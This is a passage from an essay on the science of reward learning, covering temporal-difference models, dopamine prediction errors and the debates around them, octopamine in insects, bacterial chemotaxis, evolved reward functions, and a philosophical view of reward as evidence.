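V is how strongly one cue predicts the outcome, V_total is the combined prediction from all the cues present, λ (lambda) is the size of the outcome, and η is again the learning rate. Suppose a noise already predicts one food pellet perfectly, so its V is 1. A light with a V of 0 then comes on with the noise, so the total prediction is 1 + 0 = 1. If one pellet arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light's V stays at 0. If the experimenter gives two pellets instead, the error is 2 − 1 = 1, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the light's V rises by 0.2. Rats do learn about the second cue when the amount of reward changes like this.

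The formula treats each trial as a single moment, so it can't represent the wait between a cue and an outcome. Other findings were also hard to explain with it. Experimenters could undo blocking by changing only the sensory qualities of the outcome, which need not change the amount of reward. W. J. Brogden had already found in 1939 that animals can learn to associate two neutral signals when neither brings any reward.

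### What the mathematicians added

The other main ingredient came from the study of planning. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way of solving a long decision problem by working backward from the end. Suppose a driver can get home from junction A in 10 minutes and from junction B in 20. Reaching A takes 15 minutes and reaching B takes 3. The whole trip takes 15 + 10 = 25 minutes through A and 3 + 20 = 23 minutes through B, so the driver goes to B. The driver needs to know only the best time home from each junction, however many roads lie beyond it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the reinforcement learning algorithms of artificial agents to the class of decision problems that Bellman described in 1957.

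Bellman's method needs a complete map, with the time for every road. Temporal-difference learning needs no map because it improves its estimates from experience as it goes. Sutton and Barto developed it at the University of Massachusetts while studying theories of animal learning. They had started from Harry Klopf's hypothesis that each neuron adjusts its own connections by a version of Thorndike's law. So ideas about the brain did play a part, but they concerned neurons in general, and the algorithm gave dopamine no role.

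Temporal-difference learning explained a result that Rescorla and Wagner's formula could not. If a light already predicts food, and a bell then comes before the light, an animal will start to respond to the bell even though food has never followed it. In the new method, the light's value is enough to produce an error, so the bell's value rises.

By 1992 a program trained in this way was playing backgammon. *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, dates the program to five years before the best-known dopamine paper. The algorithm was therefore based heavily on animal behaviour and not at all on dopamine.

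Sutton and Barto wanted their method to reproduce what animals do in conditioning experiments. A brain that produces that behaviour might well contain something similar, so the later match with dopamine is less surprising, and weaker evidence for a universal law of learning, than it would be if mathematicians had developed the method without studying animals. But Sutton and Barto had not tuned the method to the firing of any particular group of cells.

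### The recordings of the 1990s

The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz had been recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys since the 1980s. In one task, a small door opened and the monkey reached in for a snack. According to BrainFacts' *Discovering Dopamine’s Role in Reward Prediction Error*, the neurons fired when the door opened, not when the monkey moved, and they went quiet once the monkey was used to getting the same snack. Schultz could see that this was related to learning, but he said, "we didn't have the right concept for it."

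According to the British Neuroscience Association, Peter Dayan was at the Salk Institute in California when he realised that the neurons Schultz studied were behaving like the prediction error in artificial intelligence. Schultz, Dayan and Read Montague published the comparison in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997).

The paper describes three firing patterns. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire more. After a monkey learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and no longer changed their activity when the juice arrived. If no juice followed the light, their firing fell below its normal level at about the time the juice was due. A temporal-difference program produces the same three results. But only 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons behaved like this.

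A match of this kind doesn't show that the firing causes learning. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does, using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. In Kamin's blocking procedure, rats that already expect a reward after one cue should learn nothing about an added second cue, because there is no prediction error. When the researchers switched on the dopamine neurons as the expected reward arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue, because the artificial burst of dopamine activity took the place of the missing error. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, other researchers found that briefly silencing the neurons works like a negative error.

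### Ramps and a rival theory

Researchers have since repeated the basic finding in several species, but the standard model did not easily explain results from harder tasks. In 2019 Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded from mice navigating a virtual maze. Some dopamine neurons responded to things the mice saw, others to movement or to the demands of the task. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton theorist who worked on the data, had assumed that the standard model would explain them. "I was just so blinded," he told The Transmitter. He and his colleagues now suggest that each neuron receives only some of the brain's information about the world, so a full prediction error exists only across the whole population.

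A more specific difficulty is the dopamine ramp. In 2013 researchers found that dopamine release in part of the rat brain climbs steadily as the animal approaches a reward it fully expects, when an error signal should be close to zero. Some researchers concluded that dopamine signals value itself, which rises as the reward gets closer.

The standard equation can produce a ramp if value rises steeply near the goal. Suppose five points along a track have values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the discount factor is 0.9. The errors between neighbouring points are then 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 6.4, which is a ramp. But these errors should also change the values. The learning rule would raise the first four to about 10.5, 11.7, 13 and 14.4, and then every error would be zero. A ramp that persists in a well-trained animal therefore requires some further process that stops the values from settling. Vijay Namboodiri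 of the University of California, San Francisco, makes this objection in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*. He grants that modified versions of the model can produce stable ramps, but says that each works by a different mechanism and that they share little except a name.

Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard devised a way to test whether dopamine signals value or prediction error. Mice ran along a virtual track, and the researchers sometimes teleported them towards or away from the reward. Dopamine rose briefly after a forward jump and fell briefly after a backward one, as expected if it signals change in value. If it signalled value itself, it would have risen after a forward jump and stayed at the higher level.

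Namboodiri's alternative, "adjusted net contingency for causal relations" (ANCCR), reverses the direction of learning, so that the animal looks back from an event to its possible causes. For example, a person who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant thinks back to what might have caused it, and avoids the place from then on. In ANCCR, dopamine marks an event as important enough to justify such a search through memory. The animal learns how often a given cue came before the important event, and converts this into a prediction.

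In 2022 Namboodiri and his colleagues compared the two theories in 11 experiments, and ANCCR predicted dopamine release better in all of them. In one, mice repeatedly received sugar without warning. Their dopamine response grew with repetition, as ANCCR predicts, while the classic model the team tested predicts that it will shrink.

Uchida replies in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* that the 11 experiments tested only simple versions of temporal-difference learning. He also says that ANCCR fails to reproduce the teleport results and does not easily explain why dopamine dips further when a missing reward was 90% likely than when it was 10% likely. Joe Paton, who had no part in developing the original theory, reran the 11 tests and told The Transmitter that versions of the standard model could account for most of the data. Namboodiri accepts that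 this is fair, but doubts that the algorithm an animal uses can change from one paper to the next.

Both men have a point. A family of models that can fit any result doesn't predict much. But the teleport experiment tested the comparison of value at one moment with value at the next, which all the models share, and the prediction held. The 11 experiments count mainly against the simplest versions.

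A third proposal, from Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington at the Janelia Research Campus, starts from the fact that dopamine neurons usually keep responding to a reward, though less strongly, after an animal has learned to expect it. They think dopamine sets how fast the animal learns, and that the animal adjusts its policy directly. That would also be reinforcement learning, but a kind that needn't depend on stored values.

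### Prediction errors that have nothing to do with reward

Two studies from 2025 cast more doubt on the idea that dopamine signals reward than on the idea that it signals an error. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to listen to a burst of tones and then go to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum. (The striatum is the main input region of the basal ganglia and receives most of the brain's dopamine.) Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. It hardly responded to reward, even when the reward was larger or smaller than the mouse expected.

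The signal depended on more than movement. It shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound, and the same movement produced a larger signal again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it usually does in that situation. If a mouse goes left after low tones nine times out of ten, going left produces a small error and going right a large one.

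Such an error teaches habits. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in this region as mice made a particular choice, the mice came to favour it. Stimulation linked to the outcome instead had no measurable effect. On its own, this kind of learning would not help an animal find food, because it strengthens whatever the animal does, right or wrong. In the researchers' model, ordinary reward errors in other parts of the striatum first teach the animal the right action, and action errors then make it routine. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum learned the task more slowly and never did it as well as normal mice.

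In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) returned to a kind of learning that Brogden found in 1939. They first presented rats with cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D, without food. Then they presented B with food and D without it. When they presented A and C again, normal rats looked for food more during A than during C. Food had never followed A, so the rats must have learned in the first stage that A leads to B.

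In this first stage, all four cues initially produced similar bursts of dopamine. The bursts got smaller with repetition, but those for B and D, which the rats could predict from A and C, shrank faster and further. Fading novelty can't explain that difference, because the rats had experienced all four cues equally often. When the researchers reversed the order of the cues for a second group of rats, so that B and D came without warning, the response to B and D returned at once. It also returned in a third group, when the researchers swapped the second cues so that D followed A and B followed C. The rats were reacting to a violation of a specific expectation about cues that had never had any value to them.

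Jesse Goldberg's group at Cornell found that when a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to errors in its singing. When a male sings to a female and she answers, his dopamine neurons respond to her call and no longer to his song or to a drink of water.

Gershman, Assad and colleagues, who defend the standard theory, call its original version "probably too simple" in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* (2024). They think a broader idea of prediction error can explain ramps and responses to sights and movements, but that other findings seem to need a different theory altogether. That seems reasonable. The evidence is strong that dopamine carries some kind of prediction error, but it no longer gives much support to the idea that these errors are only about reward.

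### A subtraction in the wiring

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, an October 2025 preprint from Uchida's group, provides the best recent support for the original theory. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) asked which cells calculate the error. They trained mice without any natural reward, following one smell with a burst of light that activated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum, and another smell with nothing.

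Over days of training, dopamine activity took on the familiar pattern. It rose at the first smell, dipped when the stimulation did not come, and responded less to stimulation that the mouse could expect. Meanwhile, striatal cells called D1 neurons behaved like a stored value, responding more and more to the first smell and staying active while the mouse waited.

The researchers then activated the D1 neurons of untrained mice in seven different patterns and recorded the dopamine neurons' response. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when D1 activity began, sank slightly below their normal level while it stayed constant, and dropped sharply when it stopped. The equation predicts this pattern if D1 activity represents value. The researchers estimated a discount factor of about 0.53 per second. With one-second steps, a value that rises from 0 to 1 gives an error of 0.53 − 0 = 0.53, a value that stays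 at 1 gives 0.53 − 1 = −0.47, and a value that returns to 0 gives 0 − 1 = −1.

The small negative level in the middle matters because a circuit that only detected change would give zero there, and a model of such a circuit fitted the recordings worse. The discount factor seems to depend on the balance between a quick excitatory effect of D1 neurons on dopamine neurons and a slower inhibitory one. If so, part of an animal's impatience may come from the wiring of this circuit, though nobody has yet tested this against the choices animals make.

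Artificial stimulation can make a circuit do things it never does naturally. The group therefore also trained mice with real water, then temporarily silenced this part of the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine neurons responded less to the smell that predicted water and much more to the water, as if the mice had stopped expecting it. Their response to water that came without warning did not change.

The learned signals in the first experiment were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons normally inhibit other cells, so they probably excite dopamine neurons through intermediate neurons, which the study did not identify. In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa, who led the study of neutral cues, says the case would be stronger if stimulating the circuit changed what mice choose. Namboodiri says the results don't completely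 rule out ANCCR. Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning depends on temporal differences, or even on dopamine.

### "Wanting", "liking" and learning

Another possibility is that dopamine matters mainly for motivation and less for learning. This comes from Berridge and Robinson's evidence that dopamine drives pursuit more than enjoyment. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) defines "wanting", always in quotation marks, as the pull of a reward or a sign of it. Unlike an ordinary conscious wish, such as wanting to pass an exam, this pull can go unnoticed. "Liking" is the basic pleasure reaction, which can also occur without a conscious feeling.

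Berridge describes an experiment in which people were shown happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their reported mood did not change. But thirsty participants shown happy faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered to pay more for it, than those shown neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effect. People who weren't thirsty showed no difference.

Mice with too much dopamine also pursue rewards more without seeming to enjoy them more. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* describes mice with 70% more dopamine than normal in the gaps between neurons. They set off sooner down a runway towards a sweet reward, stopped less often on the way and were harder to distract. When they tasted sugar, their faces showed no more pleasure than those of ordinary mice. They also needed fewer trials to learn the task,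 so this study can't separate dopamine's effect on learning from its effect on motivation.

Mice that cannot make dopamine offer a better test. Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington bred such mice. They barely move, and they starve to death next to food unless they receive regular injections of levodopa. In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) gave these mice caffeine, which gets them moving and eating without restoring dopamine, and then put them in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm.

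Mice with practically no dopamine in their brains, given caffeine, chose between the arms of a maze at random, day after day. When they happened to enter the arm with food, they ate all of it, but they took about three times as long to approach it as mice with dopamine did. They appeared to have learned nothing. But when the researchers gave them levodopa, they favoured the arm with the food on the first day of testing, so they had already learned where it was but had not used the knowledge. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that reward learning doesn't need dopamine but "wanting" does.

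The same laboratory soon found that this conclusion was too broad. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, gave the mice two levers, only one of which produced food. After 12 days on caffeine, five mice without dopamine showed no preference for the working lever. This time, levodopa did not produce an immediate preference. The mice learned the task gradually over the following days, though somewhat faster than mice that were new to it, so they may have learned something earlier.

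It isn't clear why the mice needed dopamine to learn the levers but not to learn a place. Mice without dopamine tended to press the lever and then wander before they found the pellet, and the delay may have been too long for them to connect the pellet with the press. In that case the lack of motivation would have caused the failure to learn. Alternatively, learning what an action produces may depend on dopamine in a way that learning a place does not. Restoring dopamine to only the upper part of the striatum was enough for the mice to learn the levers normally and work as hard for food as other mice.

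The theory of prediction errors is about fast bursts of dopamine. A newer paper, *Synaptotagmin-1-dependent phasic axonal dopamine release is dispensable for basic motor behaviors*, describes mice in which a genetic change had greatly reduced these bursts. The mice had to earn all their food by poking their noses into a hole. One task required a fixed number of pokes for each reward, and another required a rising number. The mice learned both tasks as quickly as normal mice. Some bursts may have remained, and the brain may have compensated for the loss. Even so, together with the maze results, this suggests that dopamine bursts are not the only way for a mouse to learn about reward. This is consistent with Steinberg's rat experiment, which showed that a burst can cause learning but not that learning always needs one.

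### How much of this is chemistry?

The backgammon program learned from reward without dopamine or anything chemically like it, so reward learning does not always depend on brain chemistry. The narrower claim, that reward learning *in mammals* is a matter of brain chemistry, is only partly true. Campbell and colleagues place the subtraction between the firing of D1 neurons and the firing of dopamine neurons, before any dopamine is released. The circuit computes the error, and dopamine then delivers it to the striatum, where it strengthens some connections. The arithmetic does not require dopamine specifically, and animals that use other chemicals to signal reward would be a good place to test this.

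The case for dopamine is stronger for the drive to act than for learning. The mice in the maze were short of food and knew where it was, but they still wandered. A program has no such gap between knowing and acting unless somebody creates one, because its code selects the action with the highest value. In a mouse, acting on knowledge is a separate process, and dopamine is responsible for much of it. People who say that machines could do without this chemistry of desire are right, since a machine without it can still learn from reward and act on what it has learned.

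Neither the algorithm nor the dopamine recordings explain why juice counts as a reward. Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth. The programmer decided that winning was good in the backgammon program, while evolution presumably made juice rewarding to the monkey, whose dopamine neurons respond accordingly.

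## Does reward learning appear where the chemistry is different?

Crickets can learn which smell leads to water, seemingly without dopamine. They use octopamine, a related substance whose role in insects is roughly that of noradrenaline in vertebrates. They use dopamine to learn from punishment instead. If the same kind of learning works with another molecule, dopamine is only one way to deliver a reward signal.

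### Water and salt in crickets

The evidence comes mainly from a laboratory at Hokkaido University. *Roles of Octopamine and Dopamine Neurons for Mediating Appetitive and Aversive Signals* (Mizunami and Matsumoto, 2017) reviews its experiments. The researchers gave crickets no drinking water for three days. They then held scented filter paper to a cricket's antennae for three seconds and put a drop of water on its mouth. Other crickets got a 20% salt solution instead and backed away from it at once. Before and after training, each cricket had four minutes to explore two smells while the researchers timed how long it spent at each.

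Untreated crickets came to prefer a smell that had preceded water and to avoid one that had preceded salt. Crickets injected with a drug that blocks octopamine receptors, the molecules through which cells detect octopamine, no longer learned from water but learned normally from salt. Drugs that block dopamine receptors had the opposite effect. The results were the same with black and white patterns or coloured disks instead of smells. The drugged crickets still drank water and retreated from salt, so they had lost the ability to learn what came before the outcome but not their reaction to it.

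Work on honeybees suggested that the octopamine blockers might also block one type of dopamine receptor. Awata, Watanabe and colleagues (2015), in *Knockout crickets for the study of learning and memory*, therefore bred crickets without a working gene for the dopamine receptor Dop1. These crickets did not learn from salt but learned normally from water and sugar. However, the missing gene might have disturbed the growth of their brains.

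To rule that out, Awata, Wakuda and colleagues (2016), in *Roles of OA1 octopamine receptor and Dop1 dopamine receptor*, let crickets grow up normally and then used RNA interference, which suppresses a chosen gene, to cut that gene's activity to about 30% of normal. Suppressing the gene for the octopamine receptor OA1 impaired learning from water but not from salt, and suppressing Dop1 did the reverse. The crickets with less OA1 responded a little more to the smell as training went on, but half an hour later they responded no more to it than to a new one. The three methods have different weaknesses, but their results agree.

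Crickets also show blocking, the effect that Kamin found in rats. If a visual pattern already predicts water, a cricket learns nothing about a smell that accompanies the pattern. Mizunami and Matsumoto's model explains this by having octopamine neurons signal the reward prediction error. The model predicts that a cricket trained under an octopamine blocker will come to expect water after the smell, although the drug stops it from learning to respond. Once the drug wears off, more training with that smell should fail to teach the response, because the water is no longer a surprise.

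The crickets did fail to learn. This is good evidence that they learn from prediction errors, because rival theories explain blocking by competition between two cues and this experiment had only one. The claim that octopamine neurons carry the error is less certain because it rests on drugs and behaviour rather than on recordings from the neurons.

Octopamine also affects whether a cricket acts on what it has learned. When the researchers trained crickets normally and gave them the blocker just before the test, the crickets did not respond to the smell that had preceded water until the drug wore off. The mice without dopamine likewise did not use what they had learned about the maze until they received levodopa. Mizunami and Matsumoto compare the effect in crickets to "wanting". Octopamine therefore seems to support both learning and motivation in crickets, as researchers think dopamine does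 in mammals.

### One neuron in the bee, several groups in the fly

Researchers have traced a reward signal in honeybees to a single cell. *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* (Menzel, 2022) describes the standard experiment. A hungry bee, held in a small tube, sticks out its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae. If a smell comes just before the sugar, the bee soon sticks out its tongue at the smell alone.

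In bees, a neuron called VUMmx1 releases octopamine, responds to sugar and has branches in the brain areas that process smells. In 1993 Martin Hammer used an electric current to make this neuron fire after a smell, without giving any sugar, and the bees learned the smell. They did not learn it when the neuron fired before the smell. In bees that had learned with real sugar, the neuron responded to the smell and reacted less to sugar that the smell had predicted. The dopamine neurons that Schultz recorded in monkeys changed in the same way.

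A newer experiment suggests that octopamine does more than this. Its team included Dayan and Montague, Schultz's co-authors in 1997. In *Octopamine and tyramine dynamics predict learning rate phenotypes during associative conditioning*, Sands, Lei and colleagues (2026) tracked four substances at once in the brains of 18 bees. Ten of the bees learned after three to eight pairings of a smell with sugar.

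When these ten bees first met the smell, before they had received any sugar, the fast learners' octopamine rose sooner and further than the others' relative to tyramine, the substance from which bees make it. A reward prediction error can't easily explain this, because a new smell does not yet predict anything. The balance between the two substances may instead affect how readily a bee attends to a smell. However, the correlation comes from only ten bees. Dopamine also changed during training, and Menzel does not rule out that it helps bees learn about reward.

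In fruit flies, dopamine signals both reward and punishment. According to *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons*, artificially activating one cluster of dopamine neurons in a fly larva works as a reward, while activating other clusters works as a punishment. Adult flies have a similar division, and *The Neural Correlations of Olfactory Associative Reward Memories in Drosophila* reports that one group of their dopamine neurons responds to water, sugar and alcohol. Octopamine has a smaller role in flies, relaying sweet tastes to the dopamine neurons.

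| Animal | Main carrier of reward signals | Main carrier of punishment signals |
|---|---|---|
| Cricket | Octopamine | Dopamine |
| Honeybee | Octopamine, perhaps with some help from dopamine | Dopamine |
| Fruit fly | One group of dopamine neurons | Other groups of dopamine neurons |
| Mammals | Dopamine | Disputed; some dopamine neurons may contribute |

Dopamine thus has opposite effects in different animals, and even in different parts of one fly's brain. Whether it signals a good or bad outcome depends on which cells release it and which connections it changes, not on the molecule itself.

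### A shared inheritance

Crickets and mammals are distant relatives, so they may not have evolved reward learning separately. If they had, that would suggest it is a general solution to a common problem. Goulty, Botton-Amiot and colleagues (2023), in *The monoaminergic system is a bilaterian innovation*, compared the genes of 47 animal species. They conclude that most of the genes for making and detecting dopamine, octopamine and similar substances arose about 650 to 600 million years ago in an ancestor of the bilaterians, the large group of animals that includes insects, worms, molluscs and vertebrates.

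Octopamine is also fairly close to human chemistry. The enzyme that makes it in flies is the direct counterpart of the one that makes noradrenaline in people. *Ancient coexistence of norepinephrine, tyramine, and octopamine signaling in bilaterians* reports that the two molecules are chemically similar, although their receptors are not direct counterparts.

In their 2015 paper, Awata and colleagues suggest that the ancestors of flies used octopamine for reward and later switched to dopamine. The opposite switch is also possible, because dopamine serves reward learning in molluscs too. Dopamine also matters in roundworms. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes mutants with a defective dopamine system that were worse at remembering which arm of a maze had held food. In either case, a working system seems to have kept its function while its chemical messenger changed.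 This is good evidence that the function does not depend on the molecule, but much weaker evidence that evolution would produce the same system again from scratch.

An animal outside the bilaterians would be a better test of independent origins. Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, trained a small sea anemone, which has a net of nerve cells but no brain. They gave each animal 20 flashes of light and 20 mild electric shocks over 50 minutes. Of the anemones that received the light and shock together, 72% later pulled in their bodies at the light alone, compared with 30% of those that received them at different times.

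The anemones learned from punishment, so the experiment can't show whether they also learn from reward or whether they calculate a prediction error. Botton-Amiot and colleagues say this kind of learning could have evolved separately in the anemone's lineage. But Botton-Amiot reports in her doctoral thesis, *Associative learning and monoamine signaling in the sea anemone Nematostella vectensis*, that anemones have a key enzyme for making dopamine and two probable dopamine receptors. The computer program is therefore still the most clearly independent case of reward learning, although the people who wrote it had studied animals.

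### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nerve cells, but it can find its way towards food. It swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and then sets off in a random new direction. *Twists and turns*, a review of research on swimming bacteria, explains that the bacterium compares its surroundings now with those of a few seconds ago. If the concentration of food is rising, it delays the next tumble. Suppose it swims for two seconds whenever it happens to head towards food and for one second whenever it heads away. Each pair of runs, one in each direction, then brings it one second's swim closer to the food.

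*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the mechanism. Food molecules attach to receptors on the cell and make an enzyme less active. This lowers the level of a protein that triggers tumbles, so the run lasts longer. Other enzymes add or remove small chemical tags on the receptors. The tags adjust more slowly than the receptors respond and cancel out the effect of a steady concentration, so they serve as a short-term memory. If the concentration rises from 10 units to 12, the difference between the current and remembered concentrations is +2, and the bacterium keeps swimming. If the concentration then stays at 12, the tags adjust within seconds, the difference returns to 0, and the bacterium tumbles at its usual rate.

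This comparison resembles the subtraction in the temporal-difference error. It is fair to call it a simple evaluation, because the bacterium treats rising food levels as better than falling ones, and something inside the cell corresponds to the difference. But it is not reinforcement learning, because the difference affects when the next tumble comes and then disappears, leaving the rule for tumbling unchanged. A bacterium that has made a thousand runs is no more skilled than it was at the start. Scientists still dispute whether single cells can learn to associate two events.

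However, a program can learn the bacterium's rule from reward. In *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis*, Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio (2025) simulated swimmers that were rewarded only when they found a target. Some could sense only their distance from the target, which stood in for food concentration. Others could also sense whether they had moved closer since the last step.

At first, about 0.6% of the swimmers found the target in the time allowed. Those that sensed only distance reached about 20% after a million attempts and were still improving slowly. Those that could compare reached about 94% after half as many attempts. They had learned to keep swimming while they were getting closer and to turn sooner when they were not, much as *E. coli* does. Reward produced this rule in the program over many attempts, while natural selection produced it in the bacterium over many generations,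 but in both cases the finished rule works without a reward.

### Letting reward functions evolve

Evolution can also provide the standard by which an animal learns. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), engineers supply the reward function in AI, while biologists ultimately trace an animal's motives to evolution. Computer scientists have tried to imitate evolution's role for more than thirty years.

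In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world with plants to eat, predators, trees and walls. Each creature inherited two neural networks: an evaluation network, fixed for life, that scored its situation, and an action network that chose what to do and could change through learning. When the score rose from one moment to the next, the creature became more likely to repeat what it had just done. Creatures that gathered enough energy had offspring with slightly different networks.

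Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both evolve and learn with populations that could do only one. Populations with both abilities generally survived longest, followed by those that could only learn, then those that could only evolve. Ackley and Littman argued that evolution can find a good standard more easily than a good set of actions. A creature with ten on-off sensors can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. A complete list of instructions needs an entry for each one, whereas "food is good" is a single entry from which the creature can learn what to do.

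In one long-lived population, selection at first mainly preserved the genes that made creatures score plants highly. After many generations, it mainly preserved genes that made them approach plants from birth. Once the behaviour was inborn, the creatures had less need for the reward through which earlier generations had learned it.

In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward function evolution *ought* to choose. They separated fitness, which measures how well an agent's whole life goes, from reward, which the agent learns from along the way. The best reward function is then

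r* = the r that gives the highest average fitness to an agent that learns from r

In one test by Singh, Lewis and Barto, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Thirst didn't count, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried many reward functions, and the best ones also gave the agent some reward for not being thirsty. This helped an agent with a short life, whereas one with unlimited time could work out for itself that it had to drink before it could eat. The best rewards for an agent therefore depend on how well it can learn and plan, as well as on what it needs.

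*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) extends this approach by letting two species evolve together. The prey eat food that keeps growing back, and the predators eat the prey. An animal's chance of reproducing depends on its stored energy, so nobody has to define a separate fitness score. Offspring inherit the weights of their parent's reward function with random changes, and each weight can range from −100 to 100. An event that attracts one family of animals can therefore come to repel another.

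All these researchers wrote a learning rule that included a reward signal, and evolution, or a search standing in for it, only set the numbers in it. The simulations therefore show how a species could come to find one thing rewarding and not another, but not how reward signals first arose. Ackley and Littman's comparison comes closest to explaining that, because creatures that could evolve but not learn had no use for a reward and died out sooner. This shows that a reward signal was useful in that world, but not that every successful creature must have one.

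*Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that species can outgrow much of their dependence on reward. A reward is a single number, so it carries very little information about what a learner did right. A mutation that lets other information affect learning spreads if it helps. Over many generations, such mutations could produce animals that learn particular things quickly with little explicit reward. In this account, animals first learn what is worth learning through reward, and faster ways to learn it then evolve. The gradual shift to inborn behaviour in Ackley and Littman's world makes the idea more plausible, although their creatures stopped needing to learn the behaviour rather than learning it in a new way.

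### What is rewarding and why anything is

What an animal finds rewarding is largely inherited and differs between species. Thirsty crickets learn from water, and some of a courting songbird's dopamine neurons respond to a female's call. These rewards reflect the needs of each animal's ancestors. Zador, LeCun and Heylighen are right that a machine has no such ancestors and that the people who build it can choose different rewards.

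Having a reward signal of some kind is much less tied to biology. Octopamine or dopamine can carry the signal, and a program can store it as a number. It is most useful to a creature that has to learn things its ancestors could not have known, such as which flower has nectar today. *E. coli* manages without one because a fixed rule is enough for what it does.

A reward signal is also only a rough guide to what an animal needs. *Shocking Revelations and Saccharin Sweetness in the Study of Drosophila Olfactory Memory* describes how flies form a strong short-term memory when they learn to associate a smell with arabinose, a sugar that tastes sweet to them but does not nourish them. A sugar that is both sweet and nourishing also gives them a robust long-term memory. The fly learns from the sweet taste immediately, and a later signal from the food's nutrients affects how long the memory lasts.

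### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx builds a theory on this gap between a signal and what it stands for. He starts with the puzzle that reward in reinforcement learning is supposed to both teach the agent and be what the agent ultimately aims for. A teaching signal has to be simple enough to be inborn, but people ultimately aim for complicated things, such as the truth or their children's happiness.

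One solution is that human reward consists of inborn signals from things like food, sex and injury. De Font-Reaulx objects that science and love would then be only ways of producing more of those signals, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them directly, which researchers call wireheading. Another solution is that reward consists in achieving one's goals, including those learned later in life. But if learning a new goal requires some standard of success, the theory has to explain where the first standard came from.

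De Font-Reaulx proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. He compares them to light on the retina, which helps the brain judge how far away an object is, though the judgement is about the object rather than the light. Similarly, a sweet taste raises a person's estimate of how good a donut is, but the estimate isn't about the taste. The person can also revise the estimate by reasoning. Someone who reads that a donut has 600 calories may want it less, even before tasting it.

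The mathematics needs only a small change. The signal o takes the place of the reward in the temporal-difference error:

δ = o + V(next) − V(now)

A simple program that keeps a table of values still learns correct estimates if the signal equals basic value on average. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 1 and produces signals of 0.5 and 1.5 equally often. With enough experience and a learning rate that gradually falls, the estimate approaches 1. A signal that is wrong in the same direction every time causes lasting error. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal depends on sugar, a cake with a basic value of −1 might produce a signal of 2 whenever the person eats it. The estimate then settles at 2, and eating more cake will not correct it.

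The theory fits the flies well, since sweetness usually indicates food value and the nutrient signal can add to the information from taste. A simpler explanation that fits equally well is that flies that learned from sweetness left more offspring because sweet things were usually nourishing. This explanation doesn't require the fly's brain to represent any hidden quantity. The donut example supports de Font-Reaulx better than the flies do, because there a person changes a value by reasoning, without a new reward signal.

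It is also unclear what makes a signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx says that basic value need not correspond to anything outside the mind. He imagines a man, Kurt, who pursues holiness, and says that we could explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world were holy. But this makes it hard to tell a person whose sugar signal misrepresents basic value from a person for whom sugar has a high basic value. To tell them apart, we would need an independent way to measure basic value, which the theory does not yet provide.

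De Font-Reaulx thinks that a rational agent would not wirehead, because doing so would produce false evidence about its own aim. He compares an artificial reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know the cause. People do not always manage this, as the cocaine users kept pressing for a dose they called worthless. He expects the argument to matter for AI safety, but it applies only to a system that treats its reward as evidence. In the standard mathematical set-up, the agent learns from the same number that defines its aim, so developers would have to separate the two.

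## Must a competent agent rank outcomes as better or worse?

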